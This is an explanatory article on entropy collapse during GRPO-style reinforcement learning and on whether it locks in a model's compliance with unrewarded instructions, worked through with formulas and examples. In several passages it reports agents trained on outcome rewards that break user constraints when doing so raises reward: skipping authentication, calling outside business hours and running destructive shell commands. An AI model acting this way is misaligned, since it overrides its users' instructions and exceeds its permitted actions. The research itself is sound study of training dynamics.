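# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning and how it fixes a model's compliance with unrewarded constraints

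## Outcome rewards and the instructions they do not check

Entropy collapse is a loss of variety in a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser makes the better-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and programming, the score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is correct. Users also give instructions about how to do a task, such as answering in Ukrainian or avoiding bullet points, but an outcome reward does not depend on whether the model follows them. Whether the model still follows them after training is therefore a side effect. One proposed explanation is that, as entropy collapses and the outputs grow more alike, the model settles into either obeying or breaking an instruction, and further training no longer changes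 this.

### One training step

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt *q* and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw supplies the next one. Reinforcement learning uses the word policy, with the symbol π, for any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are tokens. The probability of a whole answer *o* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

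$$\pi(o \mid q) = \prod_t \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Because the draw is random, the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. Each complete answer the model produces during training is called a rollout.

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the model writes a group of rollouts, 64 of them in DeepSeek's own run, more often eight or sixteen on smaller budgets. A program then scores every rollout, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A raw score of 1 means little by itself, since it might be a rare success on a hard problem or a routine one on an easy problem, so GRPO converts the scores *r* into advantages by comparing each rollout with the rest of its group:

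$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this quantity measures only how a completion compares with other completions for the same prompt.

Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) does, gives a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each wrong one −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77. Some current versions, including the one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be +0.625 and −0.375. The signs are the same, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare successes.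 For example, a single correct rollout among eight gets +2.65 with this step and +0.875 without it.

The final part of the step changes the model. Soubki and colleagues write this out for a toy policy small enough to list, in which every possible answer *c* to a prompt has one adjustable number, its logit ℓ(*c*), and a higher logit means a higher probability. With learning rate η and group size *G*, the update is

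$$\ell_{\text{new}}(c) = \ell(c) + \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\left[\mathbb{1}\{a_i = c\} - \pi(c)\right]$$

where the indicator equals 1 if rollout *i* was the answer *c* and 0 otherwise. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the π(*c*) terms cancel. An answer's logit therefore moves by η/*G* times the total advantage of the rollouts that gave that answer. In the group of eight, a correct answer that came up once gains 0.16η and a wrong one loses 0.10η. An answer that no rollout gave keeps its logit, and its probability changes only because the others have moved around it.

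A real language model uses the same weights for every prompt and answer, rather than a separate number for each answer. An update that makes one answer more probable therefore also shifts the probabilities of similar answers, including some that the model never sampled. The optimiser also works token by token, and under an outcome reward GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not that token helped solve the problem. A comma in the second line of a correct solution gets the same +1.29 as the digits of the result.

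Clipping is one of two devices that restrain the update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as part of PPO, an older algorithm that uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. The ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling and matters only when the optimiser reuses the same rollouts.

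The KL penalty discourages a model from drifting away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* subtracted the penalty from the objective with a weight of 0.04, but many recent works leave it out, according to *Learn from the Gap* (2026). Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) omit it in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, arguing that training without it performs better and explores more widely. Without the penalty, no term in the objective pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

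Under the advantage formula, if all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. This is common in practice. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about one practitioner's own training runs, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics for which 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Every rollout had failed in those steps, and Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the groups whose rewards differed.

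### Constraints inside and outside the score

In what follows, a constraint is an explicit instruction about how to do a task, which a correct answer can still break. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test that adds one or more of 15 constraints to mathematics problems. One forbids commas, another requires an answer only in Chinese, and a third asks for exactly three bullet points. A short Python program can verify each of them. MathIF scores the mathematics separately and counts a final answer as correct whether or not the response followed its constraints. An outcome reward amounts to using only the correctness score and ignoring compliance.

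The effect of training on a constraint depends first on whether the reward function checks it. For example, the rewards for DeepSeek's R1-Zero covered accuracy and format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this model mixed languages in its output. DeepSeek added language consistency to the reward for the successor, R1. A rollout in a single language then scored higher than an equally accurate one that mixed two, so training directly favoured it.

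A constraint is unrewarded if the reward function does not check whether the answer follows it. Breaking such a constraint may still affect the chance of success. If it doesn't, so that compliant and violating answers are correct equally often, the constraint is reward-neutral. A rule about commas is plausibly reward-neutral.

In other cases, breaking the constraint helps. A model that reasons better in English than in Ukrainian will solve more problems if it ignores an instruction to reason in Ukrainian, and an outcome reward will reinforce that. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the same situation for agents that make phone calls on a customer's behalf, where calling outside business hours or skipping an authentication step can bring a faster resolution. The paper calls these constraints "outcome-neutral", which is confusing because it also says that violations often raise apparent success.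 When breaking an unrewarded constraint raises the outcome reward, training pushes the model towards breaking it.

Li and Shi also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks through shell commands, using an outcome reward alone in five training runs and adding a penalty for destructive commands in another five. The outcome-only models averaged 3.71 violations per episode, and the penalised models averaged 0.66. Task success was low in both conditions (12% and 10%, respectively), with no statistically significant difference, so the outcome reward alone had done little to discourage destructive commands.

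Success at a task can also depend on following an instruction that the reward does not check. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model to reason in rounds, and a program extracts a summary from each round to build the next prompt. If the model breaks the prescribed format, the extraction fails, the rollout ends without an answer and the reward is close to zero. The developers saw no need for a separate format reward because the task reward already enforced the format.

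A single example will serve for most of the argument. Take the prompt "Find the sum of the first 40 odd numbers. Do not use bullet points." The correct result is 1,600, and the reward program looks at nothing but the final number. Some rollouts explain the method in ordinary paragraphs and arrive at 1,600. Some set out the steps as a bulleted list and arrive at 1,600 as well. The rest get the sum wrong, for instance by adding the first 40 whole numbers, which gives 820. A group of eight with three correct rollouts might look like this:

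| Rollout | Number in group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points, correct | 2 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Bullet points, correct | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Wrong result, either layout | 5 | 0 | −0.77 |

The compliant solution and the violating one have the same score, so they have the same advantage, and every token in both gets the same push. The update makes the bullet marks in one solution more probable, just as it does the connecting words in the other. Compliance can still change, because the pushes from all the rollouts add up, including the wrong ones, and their sum over many groups determines whether the model complies more or less often.

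The wording of the prompt also does not show which kind of constraint this is. If bulleted and unbulleted rollouts both reach 1,600 in 40% of attempts, the ban is reward-neutral for this model on this problem. If a list helps the model keep its steps in order, and bulleted rollouts succeed 60% of the time while unbulleted ones stay at 40%, breaking the ban raises the expected reward. The only way to find out is to sample many answers and compare the success rates, which may differ for another model or for the same model a thousand training steps later.

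### The claim

Researchers have published parts of the claim about entropy and compliance, mostly with problem-solving in mind rather than instructions. Hao and colleagues write that entropy collapse makes a model's rollouts homogeneous, that the advantages then discriminate less between them, and that training stagnates. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training agents for long research tasks, reports a sharp fall in entropy while reward was still below the level that the agents could eventually reach. Further updates then brought little improvement, and the agents increasingly repeated a narrow set of search behaviours. Applied to an unrewarded constraint, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

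1. During training on an outcome reward, policy entropy, which is the model's average uncertainty about its next token, falls towards zero.
2. As entropy falls, compliance variation disappears. Write *p* for the compliance rate, the probability that a rollout for a given prompt obeys the constraint. The variation *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when half the rollouts obey and about 0.01 when 99% do, or when 1% do.
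3. Without compliance variation, training cannot move the compliance rate, because there are no obeying and breaking rollouts to set against each other.

The conclusion is that whichever habit prevails when the variety runs out, obeying or breaking, stays for the rest of training.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but none of them is safe to assume, so each is tested in the sections below. How far entropy falls has to be measured, and it differs between training recipes. The inference from entropy to compliance is weaker than it looks, because entropy is averaged over thousands of tokens, while the choice between a paragraph and a list may depend on one or two.

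The premise about variation has some direct support from the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues, in which a trait that none of the possible answers shows can't become more or less common, even if it would go along with high reward. A trait that one answer in a hundred shows can still appear many times in a long training run, which samples a great many answers. In a real model, even an absent trait could emerge, because prompts share weights and training on other prompts can change the layout of answers to this one.

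Verma's uninformative groups were uniform in reward, but the premise concerns groups that are uniform in compliance, and a group can be one without being the other. If a group has eight bullet-free rollouts and three are correct, the model still learns something about odd numbers, but there is no bulleted answer for comparison. If all eight rollouts are correct and four use bullets, compliance varies as much as it can, yet every advantage is zero, so the reward favors neither layout. Compliance can therefore stop changing on an easy problem while the model's outputs are still varied, which could be mistaken for the effect of entropy collapse. Distinguishing the two causes requires a record of entropy, reward and compliance from the same training run, and few studies have kept all three.

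## Policy entropy and how far it falls in training

Entropy is the easiest of the three quantities to record because a model already computes a probability for every possible next token. Several groups have published entropy curves from their training runs, so we can directly check the premise that entropy falls towards zero.

### The entropy of a token and of a policy

Suppose that at position *t* of a response the model gives each token *v* in its vocabulary the probability *p*ₜ(*v*). The entropy of this distribution is

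$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. If the split is 99 to 1, it is

$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056$$

Most of the remaining entropy comes from the rare token. The exponential of the entropy is often easier to picture, because it is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. It is 2 for the even split and 1.06 for the uneven one.

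A response has many positions, so *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) averages the entropy over all of them. (The method in that paper uses the negative of this average as the reward, which means that it lowers entropy on purpose.) Policy entropy extends the average to many prompts. For a set *D* of training prompts, with a rollout *o* of length |*o*| for each prompt *q*, it is

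$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t})\big)$$

Policy entropy is low even before reinforcement learning. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured 0.366 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 1,000 training prompts. This is equivalent to choosing among about 1.44 equally likely tokens at each position.

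### The fall in eleven models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the broadest set of measurements in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models (models without prior instruction tuning) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters: five from the Qwen2.5 family, three from Mistral, two from LLaMA and one from DeepSeek. The training covered mathematics and programming tasks and used four algorithms that estimate the advantage in different ways, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME.

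The model generated eight rollouts per prompt, and the researchers discarded prompts whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong. They kept the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and set the KL penalty weight to zero, so the objective had no term to keep entropy from falling.

Entropy fell quickly in every run. On average over the 11 models, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so both quantities changed very little in the last two thirds of training. These percentages are shares of the total change and don't give the absolute level of entropy. Cui and colleagues write only that it ended near zero.

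They also found a simple relation between the policy entropy and the performance *R* on test problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each model and training set. As entropy falls to zero, the exponential falls to 1 and performance rises to its ceiling, *b* − *a*. If *a* were 10 and *b* were 60, a model would score 40 points at 0.693 nats, 49.4 at 0.056 nats and 50 at zero. An average entropy of 0.056 nats per token is that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and a model at that level would have less than one point left to gain.

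For the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers estimated both constants in the fit from the first 36 training steps and used them to predict performance over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the constants depend more on the model and its data than on the algorithm.

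Cui and colleagues interpret the relation as the model trading entropy for reward. The fit alone doesn't establish this, because both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so they would lie on a smooth curve even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues restrict the formula to runs without entropy control, and they acknowledge that other researchers saw different patterns with other starting models or with training data that the model had not generated itself.

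### Why reinforcing likely answers lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with a derivation adapted from Jiacai Liu. It applies to a softmax policy, in which the probability of an action *a* is the exponential of its logit *z*ₐ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The toy policy of Soubki and colleagues is a softmax policy with one logit for each possible answer.

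Suppose that an update changes each logit by a small amount δₐ. Adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities as they were, so only the difference from the average change matters:

$$\Delta\pi_a \approx \pi_a(\delta_a - \bar\delta), \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_b \pi_b\,\delta_b$$

The resulting change in entropy, to first order, is

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \Delta\pi_a \ln \pi_a - \sum_a \Delta\pi_a$$

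The second sum is zero, because the probabilities still add up to one. Substituting the expression for Δπₐ into the first sum gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a(\delta_a - \bar\delta)\ln\pi_a = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ln\pi_a,\ \delta_a)$$

If already likely actions get the larger increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises if unlikely actions get the larger increases.

The size of δₐ depends on the algorithm. With an ordinary policy gradient, an action of probability πₐ appears in about that share of the rollouts, so the expected change in its logit is ηπₐAₐ, where η is the learning rate and Aₐ the advantage. If a likely and an unlikely action have the same positive advantage, the likely action's logit therefore rises more. The natural policy gradient, which needs more computation and which researchers rarely use for language models, removes the factor πₐ and changes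 the logit by ηAₐ.

In a small example of one training step, the model must find the sum of the first 40 odd numbers and has only three possible responses. It can use the rule that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², pair the first term with the last and so on, or add the whole numbers by mistake. These responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the success rate is 0.8 and the standard deviation of the reward is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.2/0.4 = +0.5, and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.8/0.4 = −2. The learning rate is 0.1.

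| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule *n*², correct | 0.6000 | +0.5 | +0.03 | 0.6107 |
| Pairing, correct | 0.2000 | +0.5 | +0.01 | 0.1995 |
| Whole numbers, wrong | 0.2000 | −2.0 | −0.04 | 0.1898 |

The averages, weighted by the old probabilities, are 0.012 for the logit change, −0.950 for the log-probability, and 0.0005 for their product. The covariance is 0.0005 − (−0.950 × 0.012) ≈ 0.0119, so the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.0119 nats. Calculated directly from the new probabilities, entropy falls from 0.950 to 0.938, or by 0.0121. The difference is the error of the first-order approximation.

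The pairing method loses a little probability in this step, although it's as correct as the rule. The rule came up three times as often, so its logit rose three times as much, and the pairing method's gain was below the average. Variety among correct answers can therefore shrink even when they all earn the same reward.

Entropy can also rise in a single step. If the wrong answer starts at 0.6 and the two correct ones at 0.2 each, the wrong answer's advantage is −0.82 and each correct answer's is +1.22. The same calculation then gives an increase of about 0.019 nats, because the update moves probability from the most likely answer to less likely ones. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance on Qwen2.5-7B was higher for prompts with a high success rate than for harder ones. The average covariance over all prompts stayed positive throughout the run.

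We can be less sure how well the derivation describes a real model, because it assumes separate logits, as in the toy policy, instead of shared weights. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B without clipping, Cui and colleagues treated each whole response as one action and compared the covariance with the fall in entropy at each step. They write in their abstract that the two match exactly, but the curves show only a similar trend.

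Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison token by token on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, under five training conditions, and found generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy. They suspect this is due to the optimiser, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while real training uses AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. The two comparisons also define an action differently, so they may disagree less than they seem to. The covariance argument explains the usual direction of the change well, but it predicts individual steps poorly.

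A very small share of tokens accounts for much of the fall in entropy. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues found that changing the updates for only 0.01% to 0.1% of tokens altered the whole entropy curve, and they based their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, on this finding.

### Clipping, repeated updates and narrow data

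Jin and colleagues varied the training recipe to find out what determines the depth of the fall. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and repeated some of the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. The final entropies for the Qwen model, which started from about 0.366 nats, differed widely:

| Training condition | Final entropy (nats) |
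|---|---|
| One update per batch of rollouts | 0.118 |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 |
| Clipping band 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 |
| Clipping band 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 |
| Clipping band 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |
| One update per batch, 616 similar problems | 0.024 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 |

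The number of updates matters because GRPO splits each batch of rollouts into smaller portions and updates the model after each one. From the second portion onwards, the model learns from off-policy data, meaning text that a slightly older version of itself wrote. Entropy ended at about a third of its starting value with one update per batch and about a twentieth with four. The Llama model showed the same pattern, with final entropies of 0.136 for one update and 0.038 for four.

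More updates also raised the reward on the training problems but barely improved accuracy on new ones. The Qwen model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 44.1% with one update to 45.0% with four, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

Clipping affects entropy because its upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it reaches 0.012. The limit never applies to a token at 0.9, because it would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher and introduced in the earlier DAPO recipe. Entropy then ended above its starting value. Reducing the lower limit to 0.72 had the opposite effect, because rare tokens with negative advantages could then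 lose more probability.

Without clipping, entropy ended at 0.067 nats, compared with 0.018 nats for the standard symmetrical clip with four updates per batch. The standard clip therefore seems to contribute to the collapse. With Clip-Higher, more updates per batch made entropy rise faster, so repeated updates amplify both rises and falls in entropy.

To test the effect of the training data, the researchers grouped the problems by similarity and built smaller training sets from the largest groups. Entropy mostly declined as the sets became smaller, and sets of similar problems usually ended lower than random sets of the same size. The smallest set, of 616 similar problems, gave an average accuracy of 45.1%, slightly better than the full set of 17,000, while a random set of 616 gave 41.2%. A narrow set can be enough for good results on mathematics, but the model's outputs lose most of their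 variety by the end of training.

Jin and colleagues trace the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of all the alternatives at that position. The model samples likely tokens most, so they gain most often. A negative advantage moves probability from the sampled token to the others, which spreads the distribution out. The last two rows of the table agree with this account. The contrast was even stronger for Llama, where entropy was 0.028 nats after training on the non-negative tokens and 2.18 nats after training on the non-positive ones. Positive advantages only tend to lower entropy, since the covariance formula implies that rewarding a rare token can raise it.

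### Low entropy as a sign of other changes

A fall in token entropy goes along with more uniform wording. Jin and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences in responses to competition problems and compared it with entropy during training. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for the Qwen model and 0.89 for Llama. They did not measure how much compliance with instructions varied between rollouts, which is a narrower property than variety of wording.

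The fall was also uneven across subjects. The model's uncertainty about the text of the prompts themselves fell more for competition mathematics than for IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. An entropy curve recorded on mathematics problems may therefore exaggerate the loss of variety in other subjects.

GRPO made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses more predictable, but it also made the model's confidence a worse guide to correctness. Before training, correct responses had a clearly higher average probability per token than wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. Jin and colleagues then varied an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards more varied outputs. A negative bonus, which speeds up the collapse, made the overconfidence worse, and positive ones reduced it. Because the researchers changed the bonus deliberately, this is better evidence of a causal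 link between collapse and overconfidence than a correlation within one run would be, although the bonus may also affect calibration in other ways.

Entropy and performance are much less closely related than the formula of Cui and colleagues suggests. In one run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the entropy bonus automatically to keep entropy near its value before training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, still rose, finishing at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% in the run with four updates and no entropy control. This shows that a model can improve without losing its entropy, though it doesn't refute the formula, which covers only runs without entropy control.

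The relationship between the trained Qwen models' final entropies and their test scores was also mixed. Models with lower entropy tended to do better on a programming test (rank correlation −0.89), but the correlation was +0.42 for the 2024 AIME and between −0.15 and +0.09 for the other four mathematics tests.

IF-Eval is the most relevant benchmark here because the reward in these runs covered only mathematics. Higher entropy went with better average IF-Eval scores among the Qwen models (correlation +0.63) but worse scores among the Llama models (−0.83). Neither correlation deserves much weight. The Llama figure comes from only six trained models, which scored between 76.0% and 79.4%, and the Qwen scores ranged only from about 28% to 34% while entropy differed by a factor of 60. At the least, a model's final entropy is a poor predictor of how often it follows instructions.

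### Runs in which entropy rises

Entropy falls towards zero most reliably in single-turn training with a symmetrical clip and no entropy bonus or KL penalty in the objective. Even then, its final level depends on the number of updates per batch, and small changes to this setup can make entropy rise instead.

An entropy bonus is the simplest example. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, 0.005 kept entropy stable, and 0.01 led to an uncontrolled rise, which they call an entropy explosion. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a weight of 0.001 slowed the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy climb continuously in the later stages. The workable range is evidently narrow and differs between set-ups. An explosion doesn't help the model explore useful alternatives, because much of the added variety is of poor quality. The Llama model that learned only from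 non-positive advantages had an entropy of 2.18 nats, equivalent to about nine equally likely tokens at every position, and it scored lower in mathematics than the ordinary GRPO runs.

Agents fit the premise less well, because their entropy can rise without deliberate intervention. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models with GRPO and a related algorithm, GIGPO, on tasks that take many steps. In AlfWorld, the agent does household chores in a text-based simulation, and in WebShop, it searches for and buys products on a simulated shopping site. Entropy fell, rose sharply, then fell again, and the cycle repeated.

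While entropy is first falling, the agent mainly learns the required format. The share of valid actions rises steeply in the opening steps, and probability shifts from many kinds of malformed output to a small set of valid ones. Li and colleagues attribute the later rise in entropy to interference between rollouts. The model's internal representations of correct and wrong attempts at an agent task often overlap, so an update that makes a wrong attempt less probable also lowers the probability of the correct ones.

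Their argument can be put in one formula. Let *g*ⱼ be the gradient that would make rollout *j* more probable, and let *c*ⱼ be its average inner product with the gradients of all rollouts in the group, which measures how far a push on *j* also moves the others. With the learning rate left out, the average log-probability of the group changes at the rate

$$\sum_j A_j\,c_j$$

If two rollouts have advantages of +1 and −1, and *c* is 0.5 for the correct one and 0.8 for the wrong one, the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the two rollouts become less probable on average. By this stage the valid rollouts are the most probable ones, so lowering their probability makes the covariance from the earlier derivation negative, and entropy rises. The rollouts then resemble each other less, which weakens the interference. Training can then concentrate on the correct rollouts again, which makes them more alike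 and sets up the next rise in entropy.

The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Li and colleagues compared the gradients of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model just before and just after one such rise on WebShop, and found that wrong rollouts interfered more strongly before it. They also recorded falling probabilities for correct and valid rollouts. But in their derivation the interference has two terms, and only one depends directly on how similar the representations are. The cycles may also not occur in all agents, since *Long-MDR* reported that its research agents' entropy fell sharply and then plateaued.

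If variety can return after a collapse, a habit that seemed settled could in principle change again. Li and colleagues tracked some unwanted habits, though not compliance with instructions. In samples of 1,024 rollouts from different points in training, while entropy was high, the agents repeated sentences more often and chose more product attributes that were not on the web page. They could keep these habits after entropy fell, and the habits could build up from one cycle to the next.

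## Why low token entropy does not by itself mean fixed compliance

The claim's second premise is that compliance stops varying as token entropy falls. But token entropy is an average per token, while obeying or breaking a constraint is a property of the whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long. Compliance could therefore still vary between responses at an entropy near 0.02 nats per token, where several of Jin and colleagues' runs ended, even though such a low average seems to leave no room for variation.

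### How much variation a low average allows

Let *O* be the response to a prompt *q*, and let *C* be 1 if the response obeys the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. A program that checks the constraint works out *C* from the text alone, so anyone who knows *O* also knows *C*. Compliance therefore can't be more uncertain than the response:

$$H(C \mid q) \le H(O \mid q)$$

By the chain rule of information theory, the entropy of the response is the expected sum of its token entropies:

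$$H(O \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|O|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q, O_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If every response has 5,000 tokens and the average token entropy is 0.02 nats, the whole response has 100 nats of entropy. Compliance has only two outcomes, so its entropy is at most 0.693 nats, when the probability of compliance is 0.5. The response therefore has about 144 times the entropy needed for compliance to be completely uncertain.

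Compliance can vary even when average token entropy is far below 0.015 nats, the lowest final value in Jin and colleagues' runs. Suppose that one early token in a 5,000-token response is equally likely to start a list or a paragraph, that only one of these complies with the constraint, and that this choice determines every later token. The average entropy is then 0.693/5,000 ≈ 0.00014 nats, about a hundredth of the lowest value in those runs, yet the compliance variation *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, its maximum.

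The bound does restrict compliance rates for short answers. At 0.015 nats per token, a forty-token answer has a total entropy of 0.6 nats, which rules out compliance rates between about 0.29 and 0.71. For a ten-token answer, the rate has to be below 0.035 or above 0.965. The premise is therefore reasonable for one-line answers, but it fails for the long chains of reasoning that this kind of training usually produces.

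The opposite case is also possible, with varied wording and fixed compliance. Because the text determines *C*, the entropy of the response splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(O \mid q) = H(C \mid q) + H(O \mid C, q)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the text that remains once we know whether it complies. If the model with 100 nats per response goes from obeying a ban on bullet points half the time to never obeying it, while its wording stays just as varied, the compliance term falls from 0.693 nats to zero and the average per token falls from 0.0200 to 0.0199 nats. That change would be too small to notice on an entropy chart. Some rollouts might still add the odd numbers with the *n*² rule and others might pair the terms, but all of them would use bullets.

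Entropy over classes of responses is a better measure of whether compliance is fixed than token entropy. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) calculate "semantic entropy" before training to sort problems by difficulty. They sample several responses to each problem, group those with the same final answer, and take the entropy of the distribution over groups.

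Their classes don't separate responses that obey a ban on bullet points from those that break it, since a bulleted and an unbulleted solution that both reach 1,600 are in the same class. The same calculation gives the compliance entropy if one class contains the responses that obey the ban and the other contains those that break it. But Cao and colleagues weight each class by the model's probabilities for the sampled responses, and these differ enormously between long texts. A response with a log-probability of −95 would outweigh one at −105 by a factor of about 22,000. To avoid this, the estimate needs to count the responses in each class instead.

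### The tokens that decide compliance

Token entropy is very unevenly distributed within a response. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured it in chains of reasoning and found that about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two options. The highest-entropy tokens, which the paper calls forking tokens, usually connect one part of the reasoning to the next. The lowest-entropy tokens tend to finish a word or phrase. These figures imply an average of at least 0.134 nats, so the model's entropy had not collapsed to levels near 0.02.

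Many constraints also depend on a few decision tokens, although the paper did not study instructions. For a ban on bullet points, these are the tokens at the start of a line, where the model writes either a dash or a word. Once it has written one dash, further dashes are very likely. For an instruction to reason in Ukrainian, the first word matters most, because a model that has begun in English will probably continue in English.

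Decision tokens need not look uncertain. Suppose that a response has 30 line breaks and that the model has a 2% chance of starting a list at each one, as long as it hasn't started one already. The entropy at each of these points is only 0.098 nats, and a chart of individual tokens would show a model that almost always avoids lists. But the chance of getting through the whole response without a list is

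$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.545$$

The compliance variation is 0.248, almost its maximum. If the chance of a list at each line break fell from 2% to 1%, the compliance rate would rise to 0.74. Small changes in token probabilities can therefore change the compliance rate a lot when a constraint must hold throughout a response. A ban on commas is an extreme example, because with 300 places where a comma could go and a 1% chance of one at each, only about 5% of responses comply.

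Verma argues that entropy collapses because the model has become overconfident on particular tokens, not because its uncertainty has declined generally. The evidence is indirect and comes from training runs in which an entropy bonus applied equally to every token was either too weak to stop the collapse or so strong that the output became incoherent. The argument is, however, consistent with Cui and colleagues' finding that a tiny share of tokens accounts for much of the fall in entropy.

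Whether compliance becomes fixed depends on whether the model is overconfident at the tokens that determine compliance. Compliance can therefore become fixed while average entropy is still fairly high, or keep varying after the average has collapsed.

### Variation within a prompt and across prompts

A 50% compliance rate on a test set can describe very different models. One model might obey the constraint in half of its responses to every prompt, while another might always obey it on half of the prompts and never on the rest. The prompt completely determines whether the second model complies.

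Let *p*_q be the compliance rate for prompt *q*, and let *p̄* be the average over prompts. The total variation then divides as follows:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[p_q(1-p_q)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_q(p_q)$$

The first term on the right is the average variation within a prompt, and the second is the variation across prompts. For three models with the same average, the values are:

| Compliance rates | Overall rate | Variation within prompts | Variation across prompts |
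|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 on half of the prompts, 0.9 on the others | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0 on half of the prompts, 1 on the others | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

GRPO can compare rollouts that obey the constraint with rollouts that break it only if both occur for the same prompt, which never happens with the model in the last row. A benchmark that takes one response per prompt would score all three models at about 50%. A steady 50% during training would therefore not show whether the model still varied its behavior on each prompt or always obeyed on some prompts and always broke the constraint on others.

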